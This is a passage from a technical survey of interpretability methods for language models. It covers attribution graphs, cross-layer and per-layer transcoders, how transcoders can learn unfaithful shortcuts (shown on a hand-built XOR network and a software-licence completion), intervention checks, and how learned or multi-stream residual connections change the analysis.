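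In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that one of the "capital" features responds to phrases with roughly that meaning in several languages. The Texas and capital-city groups then both promote "Austin", partly through direct edges to the logit and partly through a group of "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also connects Dallas to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas.

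The researchers tested the two-step route by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations.

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, capital-city features hardly change | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | Capital-city features weaken, Texas features hardly change | "Austin" features weaken |
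| Inhibit the capital-city group | "Austin" features lose one of their inputs | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | California features take the place of Texas features | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The result is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features to choose the capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activations.

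None of these interventions isolates the shortcut. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both routes. The California swap leaves the Dallas features active, so the shortcut is evidently too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" against a strong signal for another state. But the swap does not show how much the shortcut contributes when Texas is also active. Measuring that would require path patching from Dallas to the "say Austin" features, with the Texas features held fixed.

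Here the model clearly uses an intermediate result within a single forward pass, behavior that Csordás and colleagues did not find in their broader tests. It is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

### What frozen attention leaves out

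Because attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it does not explain how the model picked out "Sally" among the earlier words.

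Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with QK attributions. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

score = qᵀWk,

where q is the residual stream at the position that is looking for information, k is the stream at the position it might attend to, and W is the head's QK matrix. If an SAE expresses both streams as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

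aᵢaⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations and vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions. There are also terms for constants and SAE errors. For example, a query feature with an activation of 2 and a key feature with an activation of 3 add 0.6 to the score if the expression in parentheses is 0.1.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues chose a group of these heads and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required altering between 3% and 10% of all the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

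QK attributions explain attention scores, not the final attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the alternatives scored poorly. The method also calculates the scores for those alternatives, but analysts must inspect them by hand.

### Which heads carried an edge

An analyst also needs to know which heads' scores to explain, and an ordinary edge adds up all the heads and sequences of heads that could have carried the signal. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is one head's contribution to an edge. For a source s and a target t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

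aₛaₜ(vₜ · OVₕvₛ)αₕ,

where OVₕ is the head's OV matrix, and αₕ is how much it attends from the target's token to the source's.

This formula works only if an edge passes through one attention block. The number of possible head sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses, and CLTs do not remove this problem. Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has three parts, which pass through attention, the MLP and the skip connection respectively.

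With this approach, the graph loses its long edges. A feature that persists from layer 3 to layer 20 becomes a chain of 17 edges, much as it would with separate SAEs. An analyst can still recognize the chain as a long-range connection if the skip connection accounts for nearly all of each edge. The MLP parts are also no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt under study. The researchers chose this approach because the alternatives, which use features of the attention outputs or a transcoder-like replacement for attention, accumulated larger errors across layers.

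Head loadings can reveal a difference that the features alone do not explain. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both times, the features that determined the answer received strong input from features at the word "banana". Those inputs varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, different heads carried them, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another set when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

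### Tools and uses in other models

Researchers can now build these graphs for open models. The Circuit Tracer library supports both PLTs and CLTs, and EleutherAI has released the Attribute library. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide software for training CLTs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. Their graphs still freeze attention.

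An attribution graph can also be traced from a target other than the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the predicted word. Removing features that appeared only in the next-word graph changed the word every time but hardly affected the score. A graph traced from an output word can therefore miss long-range connections that the model uses to represent a concept not expressed in that word.

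Other researchers have adapted the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses PLTs to trace features in Gemma 3 4B. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses them in FLUX.1, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise over several steps. FLUX.1 has separate residual streams for text and image in its early blocks, and edges can cross between them through attention. In the graphs, image features depend mainly on the prompt in the first steps and more on the developing image later. Each graph covers one feature at one step and can take about 40 minutes to compute on an H100.

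## Telling a real long-range connection from one the method created

A long edge in an attribution graph can come from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of the network. Suppose that feature A in layer 2 produces feature B in layer 9, and B then produces feature C in layer 15. Because C reliably follows A, a CLT feature for A can learn to predict the outputs of both the layer 9 and layer 15 MLPs. The graph then contains an edge from A to C and may contain no node for B. The graph predicts the activations correctly, but the network has no direct connection from A to C.

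Such a graph lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which a description matches the steps a network takes, not just its outputs. This matters because a graph with missing steps can make a model that calculates an intermediate result look like one that relies on memorised answers, and the first may handle new problems that the second would get wrong.

### A two-step network that a CLT describes in one step

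In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, researchers tested this on a network whose weights they had set by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

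e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and the same holds for g + h with c and d. The final value i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

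The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 learned the real second step. Its encoder read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT activated no layer 1 features and predicted layer 1's output entirely from features in layer 0.

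Only eight of the CLT's features were ever active. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and directly set both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. Together, the eight features formed a lookup table from inputs to outputs.

Intervening on the original network reveals the error. Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching layer 1 makes the neuron there compute ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input, so the network gets all four true cases wrong. The network's answer therefore depends on a connection between the layers that the CLT's circuit omits.

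### Why training favours the shortcut

As the earlier two-layer example showed, the CLT's sparsity penalty is lower for one shared feature than for separate ones, and the difference grows with the number of layers. One feature with sixteen decoder vectors of length 1 has a joint decoder length of √16 = 4, whereas sixteen features with one such vector each have a total length of 16. With activations of 1 and the penalty's constant c set to 1, the single feature adds tanh(4), or about 1.0, before scaling by λ, while the sixteen separate features add 16 tanh(1), or about 12.2.

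The penalty also favors extending an existing feature by one layer over activating a new one. Extending a feature from 15 layers to 16 increases its joint length by only 4 − √15, or about 0.13, and the flattening of the tanh function makes the added penalty even smaller. Activating a new feature in the later layer would add 0.76 to the penalty. If the early feature has to be active anyway to explain its own layer, using it to predict the later layer adds almost nothing to the penalty.

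This saving is appropriate when several blocks build one feature in parallel, the case CLTs were meant to simplify. But the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so it rewards skipping a real step just as much as merging parallel contributions.

A lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation, which limits the shortcut. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 21 neurons, while this kind of lookup table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features for the true cases alone. The sparsity penalty does little to prevent such a table, because only one of the 1,024 features would be active at a time, so the main constraint is the size of the dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for the much larger range of inputs to real language models.

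### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The same researchers looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers at every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly to make the comparison fair. The imbalance therefore comes from the CLT's design. But a CLT that correctly merged persistent features would also need fewer features in later layers, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the CLT skipped steps.

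A larger CLT had a different profile across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each token a fixed total of 360 active features across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and training determined how they were divided. The middle of the model received the most, with 14.4 features in layer 16, where the MLP outputs were hardest to reconstruct. The number of active features also peaked there in a CLT with JumpReLU.

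Two parts of the profile do fit the idea that early features take over work from later layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to the low penalty for extra decoder vectors. Their method has no such penalty, because its budget counts active features regardless of how many layers each one writes to. The new method also produced graphs with higher replacement and completeness scores, but a graph that skips steps can still score well on both.

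Most CLT features write heavily to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured this in two open CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B. Features that did not match an individual MLP neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder norm in later layers. A distinct group of late-layer features that did match a neuron had only about 50%. There is therefore a lot of room for shortcuts, but a high percentage does not show whether a particular feature has skipped any steps.

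The contrast was sharper in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers added up the positive contributions to the most likely next word on a few dozen prompts, split equally among memorised passages, hand-written examples and sentences from the internet. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. The CLT and the PLTs came from different projects, though, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

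The PLT and CLT graphs give quite different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together produce this word. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other recognises lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The CLT graph also has features that promote forms of "sell", but they connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The PLT graph therefore suggests that the model uses general knowledge of grammar alongside some memorisation, whereas the CLT graph suggests memorisation alone.

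The researchers checked whether the verb-list features were useful outside the licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts listing present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model prefer "selling" to "sell". On an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph.

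This is good evidence that the verb-list direction can influence the model, but nobody knows the true circuit for the licence. The model might retrieve the passage with a shallow lookup, in which case the PLTs would have added unnecessary steps. CLTs also sometimes keep intermediate features, such as the Texas features in the graph for the Dallas question. The shortcut edge from Dallas to Austin in that graph could be a learned association, or it could be part of the two-step route that the CLT has absorbed into its Dallas features.

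### Objections and Anthropic's own account

One reader of an early version of the study objected that a single MLP layer can compute the whole Boolean expression, so a one-layer account might be perfectly good. The researchers replied that the network they built uses two layers, and that a CLT is meant to reveal how the original network solved the task. Their reply is right for circuit analysis, but either account would work for predicting the network's answers on the example's 16 inputs.

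Another reader argued that faithfulness matters only when a circuit makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but said that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs can give the same correct answer for any pair of numbers, even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Changing an intermediate value inside each program would reveal the difference, so analysts need interventions as well as new inputs.

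One criticism of the licence example was that it might be a single missing feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity loss makes such omissions likely in general and that they were working on more cases. The toy network proves that the error is possible, and the loss explains why it could be common, but no one has yet measured how often it occurs in language models.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had already listed mechanistic faithfulness as a limitation. They warned that a CLT could reconstruct its training data perfectly yet learn a different function that would fail on other inputs. They hoped to reduce this risk by training on varied text and requiring the CLT to match the MLP output at every layer. The Boolean CLT matched both layers perfectly on every possible input, so these precautions do not rule out skipped steps.

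### Errors from per-layer transcoders

A PLT is less able to skip a step because it reads the original stream just before the MLP whose output it predicts. But it can make the opposite error and represent one persistent feature as a chain of copies, as with the Copenhagen features described earlier.

These chains can also break. When the PLT for one layer lacks the relevant feature, that layer's contribution goes into an error node, and the analyst cannot trace the signal back any further. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". A CLT reduces the risk because one feature can write directly to layers past the gap. An early connection missing from a PLT graph may therefore still exist in the model.

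A transcoder for a single layer can get the mechanism wrong too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

With random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned these two features for each coordinate, as it should. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that input and rotated the features for the three coordinates so that they stayed off when that input appeared. The original layer treats this input like any other. Memorising it let the transcoder use one active feature instead of three.

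The extra feature appeared only when the training data repeated an input and the loss rewarded sparsity. Memorised licences and other common passages meet both conditions, so a PLT graph for such text could also contain false lookup features. Olah presents the note as preliminary and points out that a single-layer transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent because it must match the original stream after every non-linear step. A CLT can diverge further, since a feature in an early layer can predict the result of many such steps at once.

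### A comparison with a known circuit

Earlier researchers had partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. They found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. These findings make the task a useful test for CLTs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then measured what the most influential features promoted for about 100 starting years.

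The CLT found relevant features without the manual experiments of the original work, but several behaved differently from the known neurons. One promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year. A second was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison.

However, Goodfire chose all the features from one prompt, so some were likely to be specific to the number 11. Averaging over many prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. The feature that seemed specific to 11 was also active before a wider range of numbers in ordinary text, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy. Most of the active features were in later layers, unlike in the Gemma graphs. The experiment therefore shows that a CLT can divide a computation differently from the original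 neurons, but it is only weak evidence that the CLT skipped a step.

### Changing how transcoders are trained

The most direct remedy for the lightly penalised decoder vectors is to penalise each one separately. Sixteen vectors of length 1 would then receive a total penalty of 16 instead of 4. One researcher who tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Penalising the vectors separately also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the penalty harder to tune.

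Restricting how far features can write would prevent the longest jumps. In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to only five layers would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Shorter steps could still disappear within those five layers, and a feature that really persists across many layers would need several copies.

Olah tried a different approach, comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how much a small change in each input would change each output. On the repeated example, the original absolute-value layer has a diagonal Jacobian, because each output depends only on its corresponding input. The memorising transcoder mixed the three coordinates. Adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians removed the false feature, although some of the other features remained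 slightly rotated.

The full Jacobian would take too much computation to calculate, but the training procedure can compare its effect on random vectors instead. A transcoder might still satisfy the penalty with barely active features that have steep gradients. When features are in superposition, the Jacobian includes interference, so an exact match may not be desirable. Olah tested the method only on the toy problem, where one layer was enough.

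Another design trains CLTs so that each feature receives input from only a few earlier features. It learns a mask that sets most of the virtual weights to zero, and uses SAEs for the attention outputs. During training, the dictionaries run once on the original activations and once using only the connections the mask keeps, and the loss penalizes differences between the two runs.

In a trial on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, reconstruction improved as the number of connections rose. Many features and connections were interpretable, including in a version with about 100 connections per feature. But many features never activated, and reconstruction was poor even when connections were not restricted.

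Sparse connections should make graphs easier to read and reduce interference, but they do not remove the incentive to skip steps, because the CLT can still predict a late MLP's output from an early feature. If the CLT has learned a shortcut on the original activations, training the sparse run to match it would preserve the shortcut.

### Checking a suspicious edge

An analyst who finds a long edge from A to C can start by tracing the same prompt with PLTs. If the PLT graph contains only repeated versions of A before C, the CLT has probably merged those copies. If it contains a feature with a different meaning in between, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin, the CLT may have skipped a step. A layer with clearly active neurons but almost no active CLT features, like layer 1 of the Boolean network, is also suspicious. Agreement between the two graphs is evidence that the edge is real, but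 not proof, because both types of transcoder can memorise repeated text.

A change in direction between layers is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the earlier layer computes a distinct intermediate feature. The argument made for the Boolean network is that a layer computes a distinct feature if it writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to what a later layer writes. In the crosscoder experiments, however, MLPs often appeared to preserve a feature's meaning while writing it in a new direction.

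The next check is to block the signal from B, the proposed intermediate, to the later layer of the original model while leaving the rest of that layer's input alone. If C then disappears, the later layer was using B. If C barely changes, B was probably not a necessary step, unless another part of the model compensated for its loss. Silencing the neurons that write to C would not distinguish these cases, because C would weaken whether those neurons were transforming B or adding to C in parallel with an earlier block.

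Removing one transcoder feature at a time is a weak version of this test. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single CLT feature usually had no measurable effect, and attributes this to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features had an effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The experimenter should therefore remove groups of related features before concluding that a step does not matter. A CLT that has skipped B will not have a feature for it, so the direction for B has to come from a PLT, an SAE or another method.

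### Perturbing a range of layers

Suppressing a CLT feature is complicated because the feature writes at several layers. Suppose it writes 2 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the original model the layer 3 MLP writes half of what layer 2 wrote. If an experimenter subtracts the feature's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs, the subtraction at layer 2 already lowers the layer 3 MLP's output by 1, so the subtraction at layer 3 removes that contribution a second time.

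| Method | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Subtract at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching over layers 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They save the MLP outputs from a normal run, choose a range of layers, and change each saved output in the range by the amount the feature contributes there. They fix the model's MLP outputs in the range at these values, so an MLP in the range cannot respond to changes made in the range's earlier layers. MLPs after the range respond normally. They keep attention patterns fixed throughout to match the attribution graph.

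This procedure can confirm an edge that the CLT created. If someone suppresses one of the lookup features in the Boolean network over both layers, constrained patching directly removes the feature's predicted contribution to i, so the answer disappears regardless of what the neuron in layer 1 would have done. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, and are guaranteed to do so when the range of patched layers extends to the target's layer. If the graph contains a chain from A to B to C, suppressing A will therefore weaken B almost automatically, but the effect on C tests whether the original model uses that chain.

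To test the long edge, the experimenter has to run the original MLPs. One way is to change only what A writes at its own layer, then use path patching to compare the total effect on C with the direct effect. If the effect disappears when the experimenter freezes B, or all the MLP outputs between A and C, it was passing through those MLPs. In the Boolean network, holding the layer 1 output fixed would leave i unchanged, which would show that the effect passes through layer 1 and not through the shortcut.

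Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the CLT features inside the range after each change. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out, but repeatedly encoding and decoding the activations can compound errors. It also relies on the CLT, so it cannot reveal a step the CLT missed.

The size of the intervention also affects the result. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to negative multiples of their original values. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the activation of a feature for the second letter hardly affected the answer, but multiplying the activation by −5 did affect it. Large changes make an effect easier to see, but they can push the model into a state it rarely reaches on its own.

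### Testing unusual inputs

Inputs outside the training data can separate two mechanisms that agree on everything inside it. The Boolean network allows a simple calculation. A lookup table with one layer can reproduce its answers on all 16 inputs using four neurons of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3),

with one neuron for each combination of signs. Now let a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1. In the original network, e is 2 and f, g and h are 0, so i is 1. The largest value inside any of the lookup neurons is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so the lookup table gives 0. The trained CLT has different features and might give another answer, but the example shows how two perfect accounts of the original data can disagree elsewhere.

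A language model can be tested the same way by keeping the proposed rule and changing the familiar wording, as the researchers did with their invented software licence. If a CLT graph attributes the original completion to memorised tokens but the same intermediate features still work in new text, the graph has probably missed a general mechanism.

Very unusual prompts can make a graph uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. When a transcoder reconstructs an input this badly, missing edges in the graph are not evidence about the original model.

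### How well graphs predict perturbations

Individual checks take time, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predicted the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they suppressed each feature and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. Since total influence includes indirect paths, this suggests that at least some of the graphs' multi-step chains correspond to real effects.

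For pairs of features, researchers compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with how the second changed when they suppressed the first. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so the direct effects on nearby features were largely guaranteed. The comparison also ignored whether effects were positive or negative. The correlation supports using graphs to choose which features to test, but it is weak evidence that a particular edge across 15 layers is real.

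In a more demanding test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and measured how the streams changed at each subsequent layer. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where an exact match would give 1 and 0. The errors compounded over subsequent layers, with the direction of the change becoming gradually less accurate and its size sometimes becoming very inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause much of the error in size.

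Larger CLTs did not solve the problem, and the largest ones were slightly less faithful on some measures. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because signals have to pass through more features. So although a PLT was better at recovering the Boolean network's second step, PLTs' predictions across many layers of a language model were not clearly better.

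The case studies make the method look better than these scores do. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of features there, checked only whether other groups became stronger or weaker, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Such tests can support a broad account like "the Texas features help to produce Austin", but showing that the signal skipped every MLP in between requires the more specific interventions.

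## Networks whose skip connections are learned or multiplied

The methods described so far assume that a residual connection adds every block's output to the stream with a coefficient of exactly 1. Some newer designs learn the coefficients instead, and others carry several streams side by side. Let o₀ be the embedding and oᵢ the output of block i. In most of these networks, the input to block l has the form

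hₗ = Σᵢ c(i, l) oᵢ, for i = 0 to l − 1.

In a plain residual network, every coefficient c(i, l) is 1. With other coefficients, the direct connection from block i to block l has strength c(i, l)RₗWᵢ, the ordinary virtual weight times the coefficient. The number of possible edges stays the same unless the design forces some coefficients to zero.

If training fixes the coefficients, virtual weights are still the same for every prompt. If the coefficients depend on the input, the analyst has to record them on each prompt and hold them fixed, as with attention patterns and normalisation divisors.

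Transcoders need less adjustment because an MLP block in these designs still receives one vector and returns one. Researchers can train a per-layer transcoder on it in the usual way and multiply each edge by the recorded coefficient. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes at several layers, and each output has its own coefficient. With attention left out, the edge from feature s to feature t becomes aₛ Σₗ c(l, t)(dₛₗ · eₜ).

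### Learned averages of earlier layers

DenseFormer mixes the hidden states of earlier layers with learned weights that do not depend on the input, according to Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*. If xⱼ is the hidden state after layer j, the next layer receives

yₗ = Σⱼ αⱼₗxⱼ, for j = 0 to l.

MUDDFormer uses the same kind of sum but computes the weights from the input and forms several mixtures. Its virtual weights therefore depend on the prompt and on which mixture the receiving part uses, whereas DenseFormer's are constant.

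The weights α differ from the coefficients c because each hidden state already contains the outputs of earlier layers. If two layers add o₁ and o₂ to the embedding o₀ in the ordinary way, and the network then forms 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, the result is o₀ + o₁ + 0.8o₂. The weight on x₁ is 0.2, but the coefficient of o₁ is 1 because x₂ also contains o₁. An analyst therefore has to add up all the routes each layer's output takes before comparing layers.

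### First-layer values in later attention

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*, add a long-range connection inside attention. In their SkipV1Former, half of the heads in every layer after the first reuse the values that the first layer computed. For a layer with H heads, the update is

x + Σ OₕVₕAₕ (for h up to H/2) + Σ OₕV¹ₕAₕ (for the other heads),

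where Aₕ is the head's attention pattern, Oₕ its output matrix, Vₕ the values from the current stream and V¹ₕ the values from layer 1. An older design, ResFormer, instead gives every head a blend, λVₕ + (1 − λ)V¹ₕ.

The first layer's values depend only on the token embeddings, so a head that reuses them moves token information that no block has transformed. The head's OV matrix combines its own output matrix with the first layer's value matrix. Its queries and keys still come from the current residual stream, so its attention pattern can depend on all earlier layers.

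This design would cut the edges between heads from 28,512 to 23,760 in a model the size of GPT-2 small, because six heads in each later layer would no longer receive values from earlier heads. It also changes patching, since altering the stream at layer 5 has no effect on the reused values at layer 6, and altering a first-layer value affects every later layer at once. To isolate one connection, the experimenter has to change the reused value at a single receiving head.

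In GPT-2-style models with 125 to 550 million parameters, SkipV1Former had a lower loss than a standard transformer and needed about 25% less memory for stored keys and values. Reusing values from the first layer worked better than reusing values from later layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that early attention compresses neighbouring tokens and loses detail that deeper layers can use. They prove an advantage only for a two-layer model with linear attention. The improvement also does not show how much the deeper layers of an ordinary transformer depend on its embeddings.

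### Parallel streams and mixing matrices

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with n streams, usually four. Writing them as the rows of a matrix Xₗ, each block computes

hₗ = rₗXₗ, and then Xₗ₊₁ = MₗXₗ + wₗᵀfₗ(hₗ).

The n numbers in rₗ set how strongly the block reads each stream, the n numbers in wₗ set how strongly it writes to each, and the n × n matrix Mₗ mixes the streams along the skip path. The coefficient for a direct connection is

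c(i, l) = rₗMₗ₋₁ … Mᵢ₊₁wᵢᵀ.

For example, suppose there are two streams and one block between sender and receiver. The sender writes only to stream 1, with weight 1, and the middle block's matrix keeps 90% of each stream and moves 10% to the other. A receiver with read weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the signal. With read weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it gets only 0.26. A virtual weight of 2 would therefore be scaled to 1.48 or 0.52, depending on which stream the receiver mainly reads.

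With four streams and ten blocks in between, a signal can take 4¹¹ routes, or about 4.2 million. All the routes carry the same vector and differ only in strength, so their strengths can be added into a single number.

Repeated multiplication by the matrix M can make signals grow out of control. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *mHC* that unrestricted hyper-connections lose the unchanged path that an ordinary skip connection provides, and training becomes unstable. Their manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require M to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so it cannot amplify the streams.

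The read weights, write weights and mixing matrix all depend partly on the token, so the analyst has to freeze all three. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer language model with four streams. A typical block used the equivalent of about two streams, and most tokens in a text had the same dominant stream at a given block. The dominant stream changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 blocks in the first half of the network, and stream 2 or 3 did at 36 of the 42 in the second half.

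Most mixing between streams happened early. When Zhao and colleagues turned off mixing in layers 0 to 21, perplexity rose by 41%, compared with 1.9% for layers 22 to 42. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by 0.2%. For approximate work on this model, an analyst could probably treat M as constant in the first half of the network and ignore it in the second half, where c(i, l) is close to the product of the read and write weights. The experiment did not replace the read and write weights with averages, so an analyst still needs to freeze them on each prompt.

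A sparse autoencoder trained on one stream would miss whatever the others carry. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a crosscoder across the streams at one layer, so that each feature had a decoder vector for each stream. In their models, which had at most 360 million parameters, most features had their longest decoder vector in the same stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not have one dominant stream throughout, so results from the small models can't be assumed to hold for the large one.

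### Attention residuals

Hyper-connections still pass on a mixture. In *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), each block instead takes a new weighted average of the separate earlier outputs:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢₗoᵢ, with αᵢₗ = exp(qₗ · RMSNorm(oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · RMSNorm(oⱼ)).

The query qₗ is a learned vector that is the same for every input. The keys are the earlier outputs, so the weights depend on the prompt. Here c(i, l) is αᵢₗ. The Kimi Team aims to let a late block recover, at high strength, an early output that would become hard to detect in a plain stream as the stream grew.

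Keeping every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so a second version, Block AttnRes, divides the network into groups of consecutive blocks and adds up the outputs within each group as usual. A later block assigns weights to the embedding, the sums from completed groups and the partial sum of its own group. All the outputs in a completed group share one weight, so the weights alone cannot separate their edges.

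Researchers who patch a source have to distinguish its content from its influence on the weights. Suppose that, before weighting, sources A and B contribute 4 and 2 in the direction a block reads, and that their scores before the softmax are log 3 and 0. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the block receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

| Intervention on A | Weight on A | Weight on B | Block receives | Loss |
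|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Set A to zero, keep the weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Set A to zero, recompute the weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Remove A and rescale the other weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

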